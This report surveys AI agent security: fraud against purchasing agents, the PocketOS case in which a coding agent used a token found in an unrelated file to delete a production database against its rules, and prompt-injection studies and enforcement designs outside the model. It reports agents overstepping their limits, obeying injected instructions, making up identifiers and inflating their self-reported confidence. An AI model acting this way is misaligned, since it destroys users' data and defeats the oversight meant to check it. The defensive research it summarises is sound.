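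The early fall in losses may not have lasted. LBC's *Jump in APP scam losses as fraud ‘remains one of biggest threats’* (2026) reports APP losses of £316 million in the first half of 2026, 22% more than a year earlier. Late reporting can explain part of that rise. It probably explains less of the 24% rise in purchase scam losses reported in Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Authorized Push Payment Losses Surge 22% as Fraudsters Steal £660m* (2026), because people usually notice fairly soon when something they bought doesn't arrive.

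There is little sign so far that refunds make customers careless, which is a common worry. Providers rejected 3% of claims for lack of caution, and in a survey from January 2025 only 24% of consumers knew the rule existed. Frontier found more friction for risky payments but no clear evidence that stricter checks had put people off using Faster Payments, though its data on abandoned payments came from a single provider. The PSR plans a formal consultation on changes for December 2026 (PSR's *APP scams policy roadmap* (2026)).

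### Fraud against purchasing agents

AI agents that buy things for their users can be deceived by malicious payees too. An agent may pay the seller it meant to pay, with its own valid credentials, and still be cheated on the price. *Agentic Commerce Bench* (Srivastava and Paul, 2026) tests detectors of such losses. Srivastava and Paul both work for Gordon AI, which wrote the main detector they tested.

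The benchmark contains twenty classes of fraud and error-like abuse in synthetic traffic. The researchers based its prices and failure rates on 1,647 real services and 1,068 real settlements. They set the detector's thresholds using only honest traffic, allowing it to flag up to 10% of honest sessions. On new traffic, it flagged 6.5% of honest sessions. The table shows the share of fraudulent sessions it flagged in each class.

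| Family | Mostly caught | Partly caught | No better than chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breaking a rule | False identity 100%, reused payment identifier 96%, over the agent's limit 90% | Too many payments too fast 11% | Purchase outside the agent's domain 3%, substituted payee 6% |
| Evading a rule | Gradually rising amounts 89% | Splitting a payment to stay under a limit 53% | Rotating payees 0%, "service laundering" 6% |
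| Genuine seller takes too much | Charging again for retries 100% | Adding charges in stages 43% | Overcharging 3%, different prices for different buyers 6%, invented fees 0%, cheaper service delivered 4% |
| Manipulated or misbehaving agent | | Planning to evade a limit 72%, action contradicts stated intent 59%, obeying injected instructions 38%, poisoned tool description 35% | |

Eight of the twenty classes were no easier to spot than honest traffic. Each class contains only 23 to 46 sessions, so small differences mean little, and the 11% for rapid payments isn't clearly better than chance either. One of the eight, in which the seller delivers a cheaper service than the agent paid for, is a deliberate control, because none of the simulated data reveals it.

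Overcharging was hard to detect because honest prices in this market also change between the quote and the bill. Dishonest sellers overcharged by 15% to 70%, but 14.6% of honest purchases also cost over 15% more than quoted. To catch more of the dishonest sellers, the detector would have to refuse roughly a fifth of legitimate traffic.

Recall depended heavily on the budget. Across all attacks, the detector caught 26% with a 1% budget, 44% with 5% or 10%, and 69% with 20%. The problem is worse when fraud is rare. If one session in 1,000 were fraudulent, a detector that caught 44% of frauds and flagged 6.5% of honest sessions would raise about 150 alerts for each fraud it found.

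Tools for detecting attacks on the agent itself missed most cases in the four classes about the agent's reasoning. The widely used scanner garak recognised a standard *jailbreak*, a prompt designed to make a model ignore its rules, but caught none of the cases in those classes. It also scored zero on a sentence in which the agent planned to split a payment into three to stay under its limit. A language model used as a judge detected that sentence, but it caught only 26% of cases across the four classes and flagged 13.3% of honest ones.

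Some of the missed classes may be easier to catch in other payment systems. The benchmark's agents pay before they receive anything and can't reverse a payment. If a checkout system recorded the seller's quote as part of the order, a fixed rule could compare the quote with the bill. But if payments were reversible, a dishonest user could claim that the agent had bought something without permission.

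A detector that relies on history also can't fail closed. Refusing every agent with no payment history would turn away every new customer.

Referring doubtful payments to a person costs too much when the payments are this small. The median payment in the real data was $0.007, so a human review costing $1 would cost 143 times as much. At that price, running the detector over the test traffic would cost $138 to protect $18 of payments. The detector breaks even at a median payment of around five cents. Below that, Srivastava and Paul suggest reviewing the agent instead of the payment, once it has accumulated enough suspicious payments to justify the cost of a review.

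## Enforcing permissions on AI agents outside the model

A language model receives its rules and its data as one stream of text, which can include the developer's instructions, the user's request, a web page the agent has opened and the result of its last tool call. Any of this text can change what the model proposes next, so a line in the prompt such as "never delete production data" is only an instruction, and other text may lead the model to break it. Security researchers call it *prompt injection* when someone plants such text on purpose, for example in a document the agent will read. The model can also break the rule when there is no attacker.

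### The PocketOS deletion

On 24 April 2026 an AI coding agent deleted the production database of PocketOS, an American company that makes booking and payment software for car rental firms. The agent was Cursor, a code editor running Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6. The fullest account, NDTV's *Startup Founder Claims Claude AI Agent Wiped Company's Database* (2026), is based on posts by the company's founder, Jer Crane. According to Crane, the agent was doing routine work in a staging environment, a copy of the system for testing, when it found that a credential didn't match. It searched for another and came across a token in an unrelated file. PocketOS had created the token for adding and removing web domains, but it also gave full access to the company's account with Railway, its cloud provider. The agent used it to run a single command that, in nine seconds, deleted the storage volume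 holding both the production data and the backups.

PocketOS's project rules prohibited the agent from deleting anything without permission. When Crane's engineers questioned it afterwards, the agent listed the rules it had broken. A model's explanation of its own behaviour is weak evidence of what caused it, but the list suggests that the rules were in the text the agent had read. According to Information Age, Crane argued that these rules and Cursor's safeguards had "failed simultaneously".

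Railway's check worked as designed and allowed the deletion because the token permitted it. Abdelwahab writes on Railway's blog that the request carried valid credentials, so the system treated it like any command from a person or a script. Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'* describes rental firms that couldn't find records for people arriving to collect their cars. Railway later restored the data. Tom's Hardware (2026) reports that it also extended its 48-hour delay on deletions to requests like this one. Such a delay protects a customer even if the token is too powerful and the agent ignores its prompt.

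### Measuring obedience to a prompt

*Instruction Self-Arbitration Is Not a Trust Boundary* (Leong, 2026) tests how often models call a deletion tool when a forged note in the agent's memory tells them to, although another stored note tells them to keep the files. Across 14,294 trials on 29 models, the average rate was 1.2% counting only calls that named the protected folder, 12.9% counting also calls on a folder that contained it, and 20.2% counting every deletion call. All three rates come from the same trials, so the risk a developer reports depends mostly on which calls they count.

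The rate also depends on the note's wording. GPT-5.5 refused every forged note that looked like an urgent system command, but called the tool in 84% of trials when the note was a calm request for routine maintenance. The rate can vary with which version of the provider's system handles the request. In one matched test, GPT-4.1 made the call in 16 of 74 trials on one version and in 1 of 126 on another.

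In a separate test with longer, pre-written conversations, eight Anthropic models never made the forbidden call in 14,613 responses. The test included no legitimate requests for comparison, so Leong couldn't tell whether the models were resisting the attack or would have been just as reluctant to make a legitimate call.

### One tool call, step by step

Suppose a user tells an agent to delete customer record 123 because it is a duplicate. With enforcement outside the model, the call goes through six steps:

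1. The model proposes a call, such as delete_record(id = 123), perhaps with a reason. So far this is only text.
2. The enforcement layer puts the call into a standard form, so that one rule covers every way of writing the same action. It then calculates a *hash*, a short fingerprint that changes if any part of the action changes.
3. It gathers the facts it needs from sources the agent can't write to, such as the user's identity, the records this user may delete and the number of deletions so far today.
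4. The policy returns one of three answers: allow, deny or refer to a person. The check fails closed.
5. A separate component carries out an allowed call. It holds the credentials, which the model never sees, and it accepts only an approval that matches the hash of the call.
6. The system records the call, the facts, the version of the policy, the decision and the result in a log that the agent can't edit.

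When calls are put into a standard form, someone has to decide for each tool which differences count. In *Faramesh* (Fatmi, 2026), three requests to send the same email get the same hash even though they differ in field order, a trailing space and an empty extra field. That is sensible for an email, but a trailing space can matter in a password or a file name.

The facts must come from outside the model because agents lose track of permissions. On a long task, an agent often replaces the earlier conversation with a summary to save space. *ResidualAuth* (2026) tested whether models could still apply permissions correctly when someone may have withdrawn them. With the full history, GPT-5.6 decided 62 of 64 cases correctly. With a summary of 256 tokens, or roughly 200 words, it got 32 right, no better than chance. In another test, four models working from summaries got at most 2 of 16 matched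 pairs of cases right. When they could look up the current permissions in an authenticated source, they got 15 or 16.

An approval must also apply to one exact action. *Intent-Governed Tool Authorization for AI Agents* (2026) proposes a design in which an approval to delete record 123 cannot be used to delete record 124. The approval also becomes invalid if the call changes after the system has worked out what the deletion would affect.

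Enforcing permissions outside the model depends on the agent having no credentials of its own. At PocketOS, the agent found a working token, so it could access Railway directly without passing any of the checks.

### Fixed rules with memory

The simplest policies are fixed rules, which produce the same decision whenever the call, the facts and the policy are the same. Faramesh, which Fatmi's company develops, works this way. If the rules allow a call, it issues a signed approval for that call's hash, and the tool won't run without one. Each entry in its log contains a hash of the entry before it, so if someone later alters an entry, the hash stored in the next one no longer matches.

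On a single developer's computer, half of Faramesh's decisions took less than 2.24 milliseconds and 95% took less than 9.61, far less than a language model needs to propose a call. None of 10,000 attempts to call a tool directly succeeded. When 64 processes sent a million copies of one request, the action never ran twice.

Fatmi's figure for "coverage" doesn't fit with these. He defines coverage so that it falls below 100% only if some action runs without a valid approval, but he reports 99.93% in normal use. He attributes the gap to faults and malformed requests introduced deliberately during the test. But the design is supposed to prevent malformed requests from running without approval, so either the definition or the claim of no bypasses needs correcting.

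Agenra, a policy language with its own enforcement layer, keeps a more detailed memory. Ammanaghatta Shivakumar, Priya and Gao (2026), in *Agenra*, explain it with an agent that must send the public parts of a private report to Alice, once. The policy requires that:

- the text is classed as public and comes from an approved tool that strips out the private fields
- the recipient is the address that a designated directory gives for Alice
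- the agent makes at most one attempt to send.

The monitor stores every value the agent obtains and labels it with its sensitivity and origin. If the agent combines values, the result takes the highest sensitivity among them, so adding public text to the private report doesn't make the report public. The monitor counts the attempt to send the report before the mail tool runs. If the tool then fails, the agent can't try again, even if it's unclear whether the message was sent. This prevents a duplicate but may leave Alice without her report.

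The monitor's core is written in Lean, a language that lets programmers prove mathematically that a program has certain properties. The proofs apply only when calls arrive one at a time. They don't cover the Python code that passes calls to the core, or the application's descriptions of what each tool does.

They also can't show that the policy is complete. The researchers point out that under the rules above, an agent could run the approved tool on an attacker's text instead of the report. The result would count as public and have the right origin, so the monitor would let the agent send it to Alice, which would use up the only attempt. A further rule about where the tool's input comes from closes this gap, but only if someone thinks to add it.

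Policies with memory are surprisingly easy to break when someone edits them. Suppose a task may delete A once and B once, and the monitor uses the first permission on its list that fits:

| | Original policy | After widening the first permission |
|---|---|---|
| First permission | Delete B, once | Delete A or B, once |
| Second permission | Delete A, once | Delete A, once |
| Agent deletes A, then B | Both allowed | B refused |
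| Agent deletes A, then A again | Second deletion refused | Both allowed |

After the change, deleting A uses up the first permission, and the remaining one doesn't cover B. The administrator only meant to permit more, but the change blocks a legitimate task and allows a forbidden one.

Agenra can check a policy edit before it takes effect. On 51 test edits, its checks approved all 21 that kept every legitimate task working and none of the 30 that broke one. The researchers wrote these edits themselves, so the result is weak evidence of how often real administrators make such mistakes. An edit can also pass the checks and still be unsafe. For example, raising Alice's limit to two messages breaks no existing task but permits the second message that the policy was meant to prevent.

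### Tracking where data came from

A user asks an agent to pay the bill in a certain file, and a stranger's email tells the agent to use a different account. The agent calls the right tool with the right amount, but takes the account number from the email instead of the file. Li, Cao and Xiao (2026) call this "within-tool hijacking" in *ToolFence*. A rule that only allows the agent to use the payment tool won't stop it.

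CaMeL, a design from 2025, splits an agent's work between two models. The first reads only the user's request and writes a short program, such as one that opens a file, extracts an account number and amount, and makes a payment. The second extracts the values from the untrusted file but can't call any tools. An interpreter runs the program, tags each value with its source, and checks the tags against a policy before making the payment. Text in the file can't add a step to the program, because the model that wrote the program never read the file.

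If the bill itself is false, the account number will have the right tag and the money will still go to the thief. Tracking origins also makes some ordinary tasks difficult. In an example from Li and colleagues, a user asks an agent to log in to a website, which emails a one-time code and says where to enter it. The agent has to follow instructions from an outside source to log in, and a program written in advance may not include those steps.

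Later designs try to keep more of the agent's flexibility. IPIGuard plans which tools may follow one another and allows limited additions while the agent works. AttriGuard reruns the model with less influence from untrusted text and checks whether the model still proposes the same tool call. The repeated runs take time, and the method may misjudge legitimate actions in long tasks.

### A second model as judge

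ToolFence combines fixed rules with a model that can extend them. Before the agent starts, a separate model reads the user's request and a reviewed list of tools, but no outside content. It records what the task needs, such as one $100 payment to BillPay. A monitor without a language model then checks each tool call against those needs, including the recipient, amount and number of uses.

Because the list sometimes omits a legitimate step, another isolated model reviews only the calls missing from it and judges whether the user's request requires them. If this model approves a call, the monitor adds a permission for it, and the agent must propose the call again and pass the normal check.

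Li and colleagues compared ToolFence with CaMeL and other defences on four sets of simulated attacks. These results are for agents using the model Qwen3-max. The first four rows give the share of attacks that succeeded.

| | No defence | CaMeL | ToolFence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions hidden in documents and tool results (AgentDojo) | 21.2% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Hidden instructions and poisoned memory (ASB) | 40.2% | 10.4% | 4.2% |
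| Attacks spread over many steps (AgentLAB) | 76.3% | 35.2% | 29.4% |
| Malicious tool descriptions (MCPTox) | 38.1% | 12.3% | 6.1% |
| Ordinary AgentDojo tasks completed, with no attack | 66.3% | 43.1% | 64.3% |

On a subset of tasks, ToolFence's developers reported a runtime overhead of 1.63 times for ToolFence and 12.95 times for CaMeL. They ran CaMeL themselves, so its results come from a competitor. They also used the same model for both of CaMeL's roles, and a different choice might have let it complete more tasks. It is still plausible that CaMeL completes fewer tasks than ToolFence, because a program fixed in advance leaves the agent less room to adapt.

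Nearly three in ten of the long attacks still got past ToolFence. The judge is a model, GPT-4.1-mini, and the proposal it reviews may contain values that an attacker supplied. The same model also wrote the initial list. If it misunderstands a request when writing the list, it may repeat the mistake when reviewing the call, a common-cause failure.

### What a verifier costs

*The Verifier Tax* (Sah, Sah and colleagues, 2026) measured how having a model check every action affects an agent's work. The agents handled customer requests for a simulated airline and online shop, under written procedures such as confirming a customer's identity before changing a booking. In the checked version, the same model planned the next step, proposed an action and then, with a different prompt, accepted or rejected it.

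The study covers 2,970 runs with two small models, GPT-OSS-20B and GLM-4-9B. Checking multiplied token use by 2.0 to 2.8 and model calls by 1.6 to 2.2.

The paper's subtitle refers to "horizon dependent" trade-offs, and a check on every action could well do more harm as a conversation gets longer. The results don't show this clearly. The table gives the share of airline tasks completed within a certain number of turns:

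| Turns | GPT-OSS-20B, unchecked | GPT-OSS-20B, checked | GLM-4-9B, unchecked | GLM-4-9B, checked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 16.0% | 9.3% | 2.7% | 3.3% |
| 10 | 22.7% | 20.7% | 14.7% | 14.0% |
| 15 | 22.7% | 22.0% | 22.0% | 20.7% |
| 30 | 22.7% | 23.3% | 28.7% | 25.3% |

With GPT-OSS-20B, the checked agent trailed the unchecked one by 6.7 percentage points at five turns, but the gap had closed by the end. With GLM-4-9B, the gap grew to 3.4 points, which is smaller than the statistical uncertainty. Sah and colleagues give a second figure of 17.3% for the unchecked GLM-4-9B agent at 15 turns, which would put the checked agent ahead. In the shop, final success rates with and without checking differed by less than one point for both models.

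Checking the agent's proposals did little for safety either. With GPT-OSS-20B in the simulated shop, the verifier rejected 94.1% of the proposals that broke a rule, yet the agent completed only 0.6% of tasks without breaking any. It failed mostly by making up identifiers, as the unchecked agent also did. When one customer was reluctant to give their details, the unchecked agent entered a placeholder name and postcode, and the shop accepted them.

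Sah and colleagues emphasise that agents rarely recovered after a rejection, with rates from almost zero to 21%. Most of these failures would probably have happened anyway, because the agents completed only 21.3% of tasks in runs without rejections or technical errors, compared with 18.7% in runs with rejections only. Larger models may also recover better.

The verifier in this study didn't fully enforce its decisions, because after three rejections in a row the system carried out the agent's last proposal anyway. This happened in only 28 runs. To catch the made-up identifiers, Sah and colleagues suggest a fixed rule that rejects any identifier the agent didn't get from an earlier tool result, which requires remembering those results but doesn't require a second model.

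### Networks and operating systems

Coding agents often have access to a shell, a tool that can run any command, and the PocketOS agent used an ordinary command-line program to contact Railway. It is usually easier to restrict what any command can access than to write a shell policy that recognises every command that can delete something, including scripts the agent has just written.

An operating system can run the agent under its own account or in a *sandbox*, where it can access only the project's folder. If the agent tries to open a file elsewhere, the operating system blocks it, whatever command it uses. The agent can still delete everything inside the folder and use any powerful access token stored there.

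*Rethinking Agent Security as a Networking Problem* (Tran, Dhesi and colleagues, 2026) proposes a similar barrier for network traffic. Each agent gets a *sidecar*, a separate program that all the agent's messages must pass through. The sidecar can allow a message, remove sensitive parts, block it or ask the user. Its rules come from a central system that the agents can't reach.

Fixed network rules can stop an agent from contacting an unapproved service, but not from sending too much information to an approved one. Tran and colleagues therefore send doubtful messages to a second engine that evaluates their content and purpose, which reintroduces the uncertainty of a model's judgement. They present the architecture as a starting point for research.

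A rule based only on the destination probably wouldn't have helped PocketOS. An agent that manages a company's servers needs to contact the cloud provider, and a request to delete a volume can go to the same address as a harmless one. The sidecar would have to read the contents of each request. It could also hold the token and add it only to approved requests, so the agent would never have it.

The four designs would have needed different things to stop that command:

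| Design | What it relies on | What could have stopped the PocketOS command |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed rules with memory | Someone having written the right rule | A rule against deleting volumes |
| Tracking data | Correct labels for every source | A rule against using credentials from files the user didn't name |
| A second model | The judge understanding the task | A judgement that the task didn't require deleting a volume |
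| Network or operating system | No other way out of the sandbox | A sandbox that didn't contain the token |

Except for the sandbox, each of these would also have required closing off every other route to Railway.

### Approval in coding agents

Coding agents commonly ask the user before they do something risky. *When Neither Side Confirms* (November 2026) tested whether asking prevents deletions through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting models to tools. Two terminal-based coding agents, OpenAI's Codex CLI and Crush, showed the user an approval dialog before any call reached the tool. If the user cancelled, nothing was deleted.

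Developers can also build agents with software kits and run them with no user present. In tests of such agents, using four models and four kits, a tool that lists notes returned the titles along with an instruction to delete one of the notes. When the deletion tool had only a label describing its risk, the models attempted the deletion in 180 of 320 runs, and every attempt succeeded. Attempts varied widely by model, from 8 of 80 runs to all 80. The choice of kit made little difference, as each kit carried out the deletion in 105 to 126 of its 240 runs across all conditions.

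Another version of the tool would not delete anything unless the call included "confirm=true". The models often added this themselves, even when the planted instruction didn't mention it, and 127 of 169 such attempts succeeded. A confirmation that the requester can fill in is only declared intent, but it becomes a check on permission when someone else must supply the value.

### Signed tokens

Leong tested a check that the model can't satisfy by itself. The system that runs the tools would delete files only if the call included a valid signed token. The agent's memory contained a forged note urging the model to delete them without one. Each result is based on 316 to 450 trials.

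| Model | Attempted the forbidden deletion | Deletions carried out without a token |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | 99.4% | 0% |
| GPT-4.1-nano | 100% | 0% |
| GPT-5.1 | 100% | 0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0% | 0% |

When the deletion was authorised, it went through in 97.5% to 98.2% of trials for the three models that attempted it, so false refusals were rare.

Leong stresses that the zeros hold by construction. The program refuses every call without a token, so the zeros confirm that it works but don't measure how well the system would withstand an attacker who adapts to it. The attempt rates are more informative, because they show that in this set-up three of the models offered no protection of their own. Claude Haiku 4.5 made no attempts, so its row provides no evidence about the check.

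In October 2026 Leong published a revised version of the paper that withdrew several earlier claims and added a test on real files. No code or data accompany it, and nobody has independently replicated the results. In the new test, GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro worked with a token that covered a single folder. They tried 83 times to delete something outside the folder, and every attempt failed.

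In 34 of those attempts, the model used a link inside the folder that led outside it. An earlier version of the check, which used only the text of the file's path, would have allowed all 34. Leong also found that a signed record dated ten minutes in the future passed the freshness test, because the program calculated a negative age and treated it as recent. Either of these small mistakes could have undermined a check whose cryptography was sound.

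The check also covered only the tools on its list, and Gemini made three calls to a code-execution tool that wasn't on it. The test system did nothing with those calls, but in a working product such a tool could access the same files without being checked.

Legitimate deletions succeeded in 120 of 150 trials. Most of the 30 failures happened because the test cut off long replies from Claude Sonnet 5. With a higher limit on reply length, the number of successes rose to 144.

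The token offered no protection when an attacker's text contained an instruction to delete something inside the permitted folder. The agent complied in 31 of 42 trials, and in 36 of 42 with the higher limit. As with Hardy's compiler, the program had the authority to act, but the person making the request did not. The token specified which folder the agent could delete from, but not which files the user wanted deleted.

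## Actions that are permitted but not what the user meant

As with the folder token, an action can pass every check and still be wrong, because a policy usually captures only part of what someone meant.

Suppose Maria tells an AI agent, "Book me a cheap flight to Rome on Friday." She is going to a wedding there at three that afternoon but doesn't mention it. The agent buys the cheapest ticket, for a flight that lands at nine in the evening. It is allowed to buy tickets, the price is within its limit, and the flight is on Friday.

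| | In this example | What others can find out |
|---|---|---|
| What the user wants | To reach Rome before the wedding | Only Maria knows, unless she tells them |
| What the user said | "A cheap flight to Rome on Friday" | Anyone with the message can read it |
| What the agent says it is doing | "Booking the cheapest Friday flight, as requested" | The statement is on record, but the agent wrote it |
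| What an observer infers | Price matters more to her than time | The inference may be wrong |

Maria's message and the agent's statement are both declared intent. Her message is incomplete evidence of what she wants. The agent's statement is weaker evidence, since an agent that has misunderstood her, or that an attacker has hijacked, can write the same sentence. (People deceived into paying a fraudster have a related problem, because they order a payment they wouldn't want if they knew the facts.)

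### Comparing an action with a declaration

One proposal would have agents declare their intent before every action, so that a program can compare the two. Sato (2026), in *The Intent Declaration Primitive (IDP) for Agentic AI Systems*, sets out the procedure:

1. The agent submits the name of the action, its goal, the kind of reasoning behind it, and its confidence on a scale from 0 to 1.
2. The enforcement layer stores this declaration in a log that the agent can't edit.
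3. It applies its policy and, if the policy allows the action, carries it out.
4. It compares the name of the declared action with the name of the executed one, character by character. If they differ, the session stops until a person decides what to do.

The comparison would catch an agent that declares "read record" and then deletes the record, whether the cause was a programming error or an attacker who took over in between. It would miss a hijacked agent that declares a payment, gives a plausible goal, and makes the payment. The two names match, so the log marks the declaration as verified. Sato acknowledges that the declaration isn't proof of intent. It is useful because it gives investigators a record made before the action, which nobody can rewrite to fit the outcome.

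Some of the draft's sample policies rely on the declaration more than this allows. One permits a payment only if the agent says it is following an instruction, and another lets the agent close a booking only if its stated confidence is at least 0.8. The agent supplies both values, so if it is refused after reporting 0.6, it can try again with 0.8. Unlike the confidence score, the count of earlier refusals is trusted data, because the enforcement layer takes it from its own log and must not accept it from the agent. A later version from Sato discusses agents that inflate their confidence and adds a warning for poorly calibrated scores.

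The proposal is an individual submission to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops internet standards. Anyone can submit such a draft, and the IETF doesn't endorse a draft by publishing it. The "Standards Track" label on the first page is the status the author hopes it will get.

### Turning a request into signed limits

Payment systems for AI agents take a different approach, in which the user signs limits before the agent spends anything. Google published the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) in 2025, and version 0.2, from April 2026, covers purchases made while the user is away. Aviv, Gandh and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Mandate*, analyse the security of that version. A purchase goes like this:

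1. The agent drafts the limits, such as one camera for at most $50.
2. A separate program without a language model, the *trusted surface*, displays the limits. If the user approves, the system produces signed *open mandates*, which contain the limits and the agent's public key.
3. The user leaves. The agent chooses a product, and the merchant signs a checkout listing the details of the sale.
4. The agent writes *closed mandates* for this checkout and signs them with its own key.
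5. The merchant checks the mandate for the purchase. A *credential provider*, such as a digital wallet company, checks the mandate for the payment and issues a payment credential for this purchase only.

If the user stays present, open mandates are unnecessary. The user approves the closed mandates directly, much as a bank customer approves an amount and payee under dynamic linking.

The AP2 documentation distinguishes a Checkout Mandate, which the merchant receives, from a Payment Mandate, which authorises the payment. Both closed mandates contain a hash of the same signed checkout, so nobody can attach the payment approval to a different purchase. If one open mandate covers several purchases, the verifiers also have to keep a running total.

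| Question | Can the merchant or the payment side verify it? |
|---|---|
| Did the user approve these limits? | Yes, if they trust whoever holds the signing key |
| Is this the agent the user authorised? | Yes, from the agent's key |
| Is this the checkout the merchant signed? | Yes, from the hash |
| Is the purchase within the signed limits? | Yes |
| Do the signed limits match what the user asked for? | No |
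| Is it the camera the user had in mind? | No |

The first answer is conditional because a company that provides agents may hold the signing key for the user. The merchant must then trust that the company showed the limits correctly and recorded a genuine approval.

A precise signature can also cover a vague description. AP2's *Checkout Mandate* page leaves the contents of a checkout outside the specification, unless the merchant uses AP2 with a companion protocol that defines them. A hash of "camera, $50" is as valid as a hash of a description that gives the exact model and condition.

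### The camera purchase

Aviv and colleagues show how a mandate's limits can be wrong before anyone signs it. In their example, a user asks an agent to buy one camera for no more than $50. The agent relies on terms supplied by the merchant to draft the mandate, which ends up permitting more than the user asked for.

| | The user's request | The signed limits | The purchase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Item | One camera | One camera | One camera |
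| Price | At most $50 | $50 to $80 | $80 |
| Payee | Not specified | Anyone | The merchant |

The merchant charges $80, which is $30 more than the user wanted to pay. The signatures are genuine and the purchase is within the signed limits, so every verifier accepts it. The verifiers would have refused the purchase if they had compared the price with the original request, but they never receive that request.

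The user saw the $80 limit and accepted the approval screen's description of the extra $30 as room for costs at checkout. It is therefore hard to call the payment unauthorised, even though the user had asked for something else.

The proposed repair has three parts. Information from the merchant keeps a label showing its source. It may supply a price or a fee, but it can never justify raising a limit or dropping a restriction. A fixed rule outside the model compares the draft with the user's limit and rejects it because 80 is more than 50. The trusted surface then displays the exact maximum, states plainly if the agent may pay anyone, and signs only what it has displayed.

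If a language model extracts the $50 limit from the user's message and misreads it as $80, the rule will allow purchases of up to $80. It would be safer for the user to type the limit into the trusted surface. The rule will also cause some false refusals, such as when a $48 camera costs $5 to ship, and the user will then have to decide whether to raise the limit.

Aviv and colleagues built their own test system because they couldn't find a complete public deployment of AP2. Their example shows that the gap is possible, but not how often shoppers would lose money this way. It is one of five demonstrations in their study, which catalogues 48 threats and rates eight as high risk.

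### Verifiable Intent

In early 2026 Mastercard and Google released a similar specification, *Verifiable Intent*, which Mastercard has published with a sample implementation. A page by Legal Context Protocol describes its first two layers. In the first, the card issuer signs a credential that ties the customer to a card and lasts about a year. In the second, the customer signs the limits on what the agent may do, such as a range of amounts. The agent's own credential is the last in the chain.

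The FIDO Alliance, an industry group that develops login standards, describes a biometric step in which the customer confirms that they intend to pay. Each party then receives only the information it needs, so a merchant can check that the customer authorised the purchase without seeing everything the issuer sees.

The project's description, Mastercard's *Verifiable Intent (VI)*, starts from the problem that nobody in a transaction can verify that an agent's actions reflect the user's wishes. The specification provides only evidence that the actions were within the scope the user delegated. Buying the $80 camera would also be within that scope if the customer had signed the wider limits. *Their Own Spec Names the Gap Commit Fills* (Pico, 2026), a vendor's blog post, adds that proof of authorisation doesn't show that an agent is trustworthy.

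In *Protecting the System, Stranding the User*, a 2026 workshop paper, Bhatia and Neuman object to the name "verified intent". They consider the cryptography sound. It binds the amount, merchant and time window, and carries the user's open-ended instructions without claiming to enforce them. But they worry that the name will lead auditors and customers to believe the cryptography also solves the harder problem of enforcing those instructions. "Verifiable limits" would be more accurate.

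### Whether a program can check what someone meant

Bhatia and Neuman distinguish between whether an action follows the rules, such as staying within a budget, and whether it does what the user wanted. A program can give a yes-or-no answer to the first question, and anyone can confirm that answer afterwards. They argue that no deterministic check can settle the second question.

One argument for that view uses Rice's theorem, which implies that no program can determine, for every other program, whether that program has a given non-trivial property of behaviour. Bhatia and Neuman cite a review by Shi and colleagues that applies the theorem to AI agents. They also cite SentinelAgent, a system for controlling chains of agents, whose designers concluded that deterministic checks of intent are infeasible and treat intent as the one property they can only estimate.

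An enforcement layer can check one proposed action at a time, without predicting everything an agent might ever do. Rice's theorem doesn't rule out such checks if the policy clearly defines what is forbidden.

Bhatia and Neuman's own argument is stronger because it doesn't depend on the theorem. They say that intent has no formal definition, so an action can't be compared with it exactly. No one can observe the user's state of mind afterward to check, either. Users can complain or accept the result, but someone who accepts a mediocre hotel may only be tolerating it, and someone who is unhappy with a flight may have wanted exactly that flight until it was delayed.

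How much this problem matters depends on how specific the request is. If Maria asks an agent to delete invoice 1047, a program can compare the number in her message with the number in the action and will probably catch an error. If she asks the agent to "tidy up the invoices", the program can't make such a comparison. Most useful requests fall between these two, so a system can often check part of a request exactly but has to estimate the rest.

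Bhatia and Neuman therefore want systems to report a pass or fail for the rules and, separately, a score for intent that is explicitly marked as uncertain. The score needed to proceed should depend mainly on whether anyone can undo the action.

Deciding whether to ask the user before acting is like a bank deciding whether to challenge a doubtful payment. Suppose asking costs £1 and the user answers correctly. If the agent might file a document in the wrong folder, which costs £4 to fix, it should ask only when the probability that the user doesn't want the action is above 25%. If it might permanently delete data worth £10,000, it should ask when that probability is above 0.01%, or one in 10,000. Engineers would need tens of thousands of cases with known answers to test whether a score estimating this probability is accurate at that level. The answers available to them are mostly users' reactions,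 which Bhatia and Neuman consider a poor substitute for what the users originally meant. For irreversible actions, requiring approval every time is probably better than relying on a score.

A score also loses its meaning when it passes between companies. If Maria's agent tells a hotel's agent that it is 92% sure she wants a booking, the hotel can't see the conversation behind that number. It can trust the number, try to work out her wishes without the evidence, or ask for the conversation, which may contain private information. Bhatia and Neuman say a system that can't assess such a score should refuse to act on it.

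### Letting a model judge

Methods that use a model to judge intent produce an estimate. *Intent-Aware Protection for AI Agents* (Copty, Haiby and colleagues, 2026) describes three that compare an agent's behaviour with the user's request. AlignmentCheck examines the agent's reasoning and actions for signs that someone has diverted it from its goal. Task Shield checks whether each instruction and tool call contributes to the user's goals. MELON hides the user's request and runs the agent again. If the agent still makes the same tool call, the call probably came from something else, such as an instruction hidden in a web page.

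Copty and colleagues at Microsoft instead compare the agent's behaviour with the purpose for which an organisation deployed it, which they record in an *Intent Profile*. The profile covers the agent's mission, permitted tasks, tools, data and prohibited behaviour. It draws on the organisation's policies, the agent's role and the developer's configuration, which take precedence in that order if they conflict.

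The user's request isn't part of the profile, because the user may be mistaken or malicious. A request to analyse a malicious prompt may suit a security agent but not a travel agent. This method can therefore flag an action that the user wants but the organisation doesn't. It may also fail to flag Maria's late flight, since a travel agent is meant to buy cheap tickets.

The researchers tested the profile in three ways:

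| Test | Without the profile | With the profile |
|---|---|---|
| Sorting requests into benign, out of scope, abusive or malicious (macro-F1) | 45% | 79% |
| Detecting out-of-scope requests in that test (F1) | 8% | 76% |
| Detecting harmful behaviour after the agent has acted (AUROC) | 0.909 with AlignmentCheck | 0.949 |
| Filtering untrusted input (protection success) | 78% with DataFilter | 85% |

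Macro-F1 is the average of the F1 scores for the four classes. AUROC is the probability that a detector scores a randomly chosen bad case higher than a randomly chosen good one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

The first test used 887 examples for 35 agents. A detector that received the same agent's raw configuration scored only 45%, so organising the information seems to help more than just providing it. But the researchers created the benchmark themselves and decided which class each example belonged to before a language model wrote it. Real requests are less likely to fit neatly into one class.

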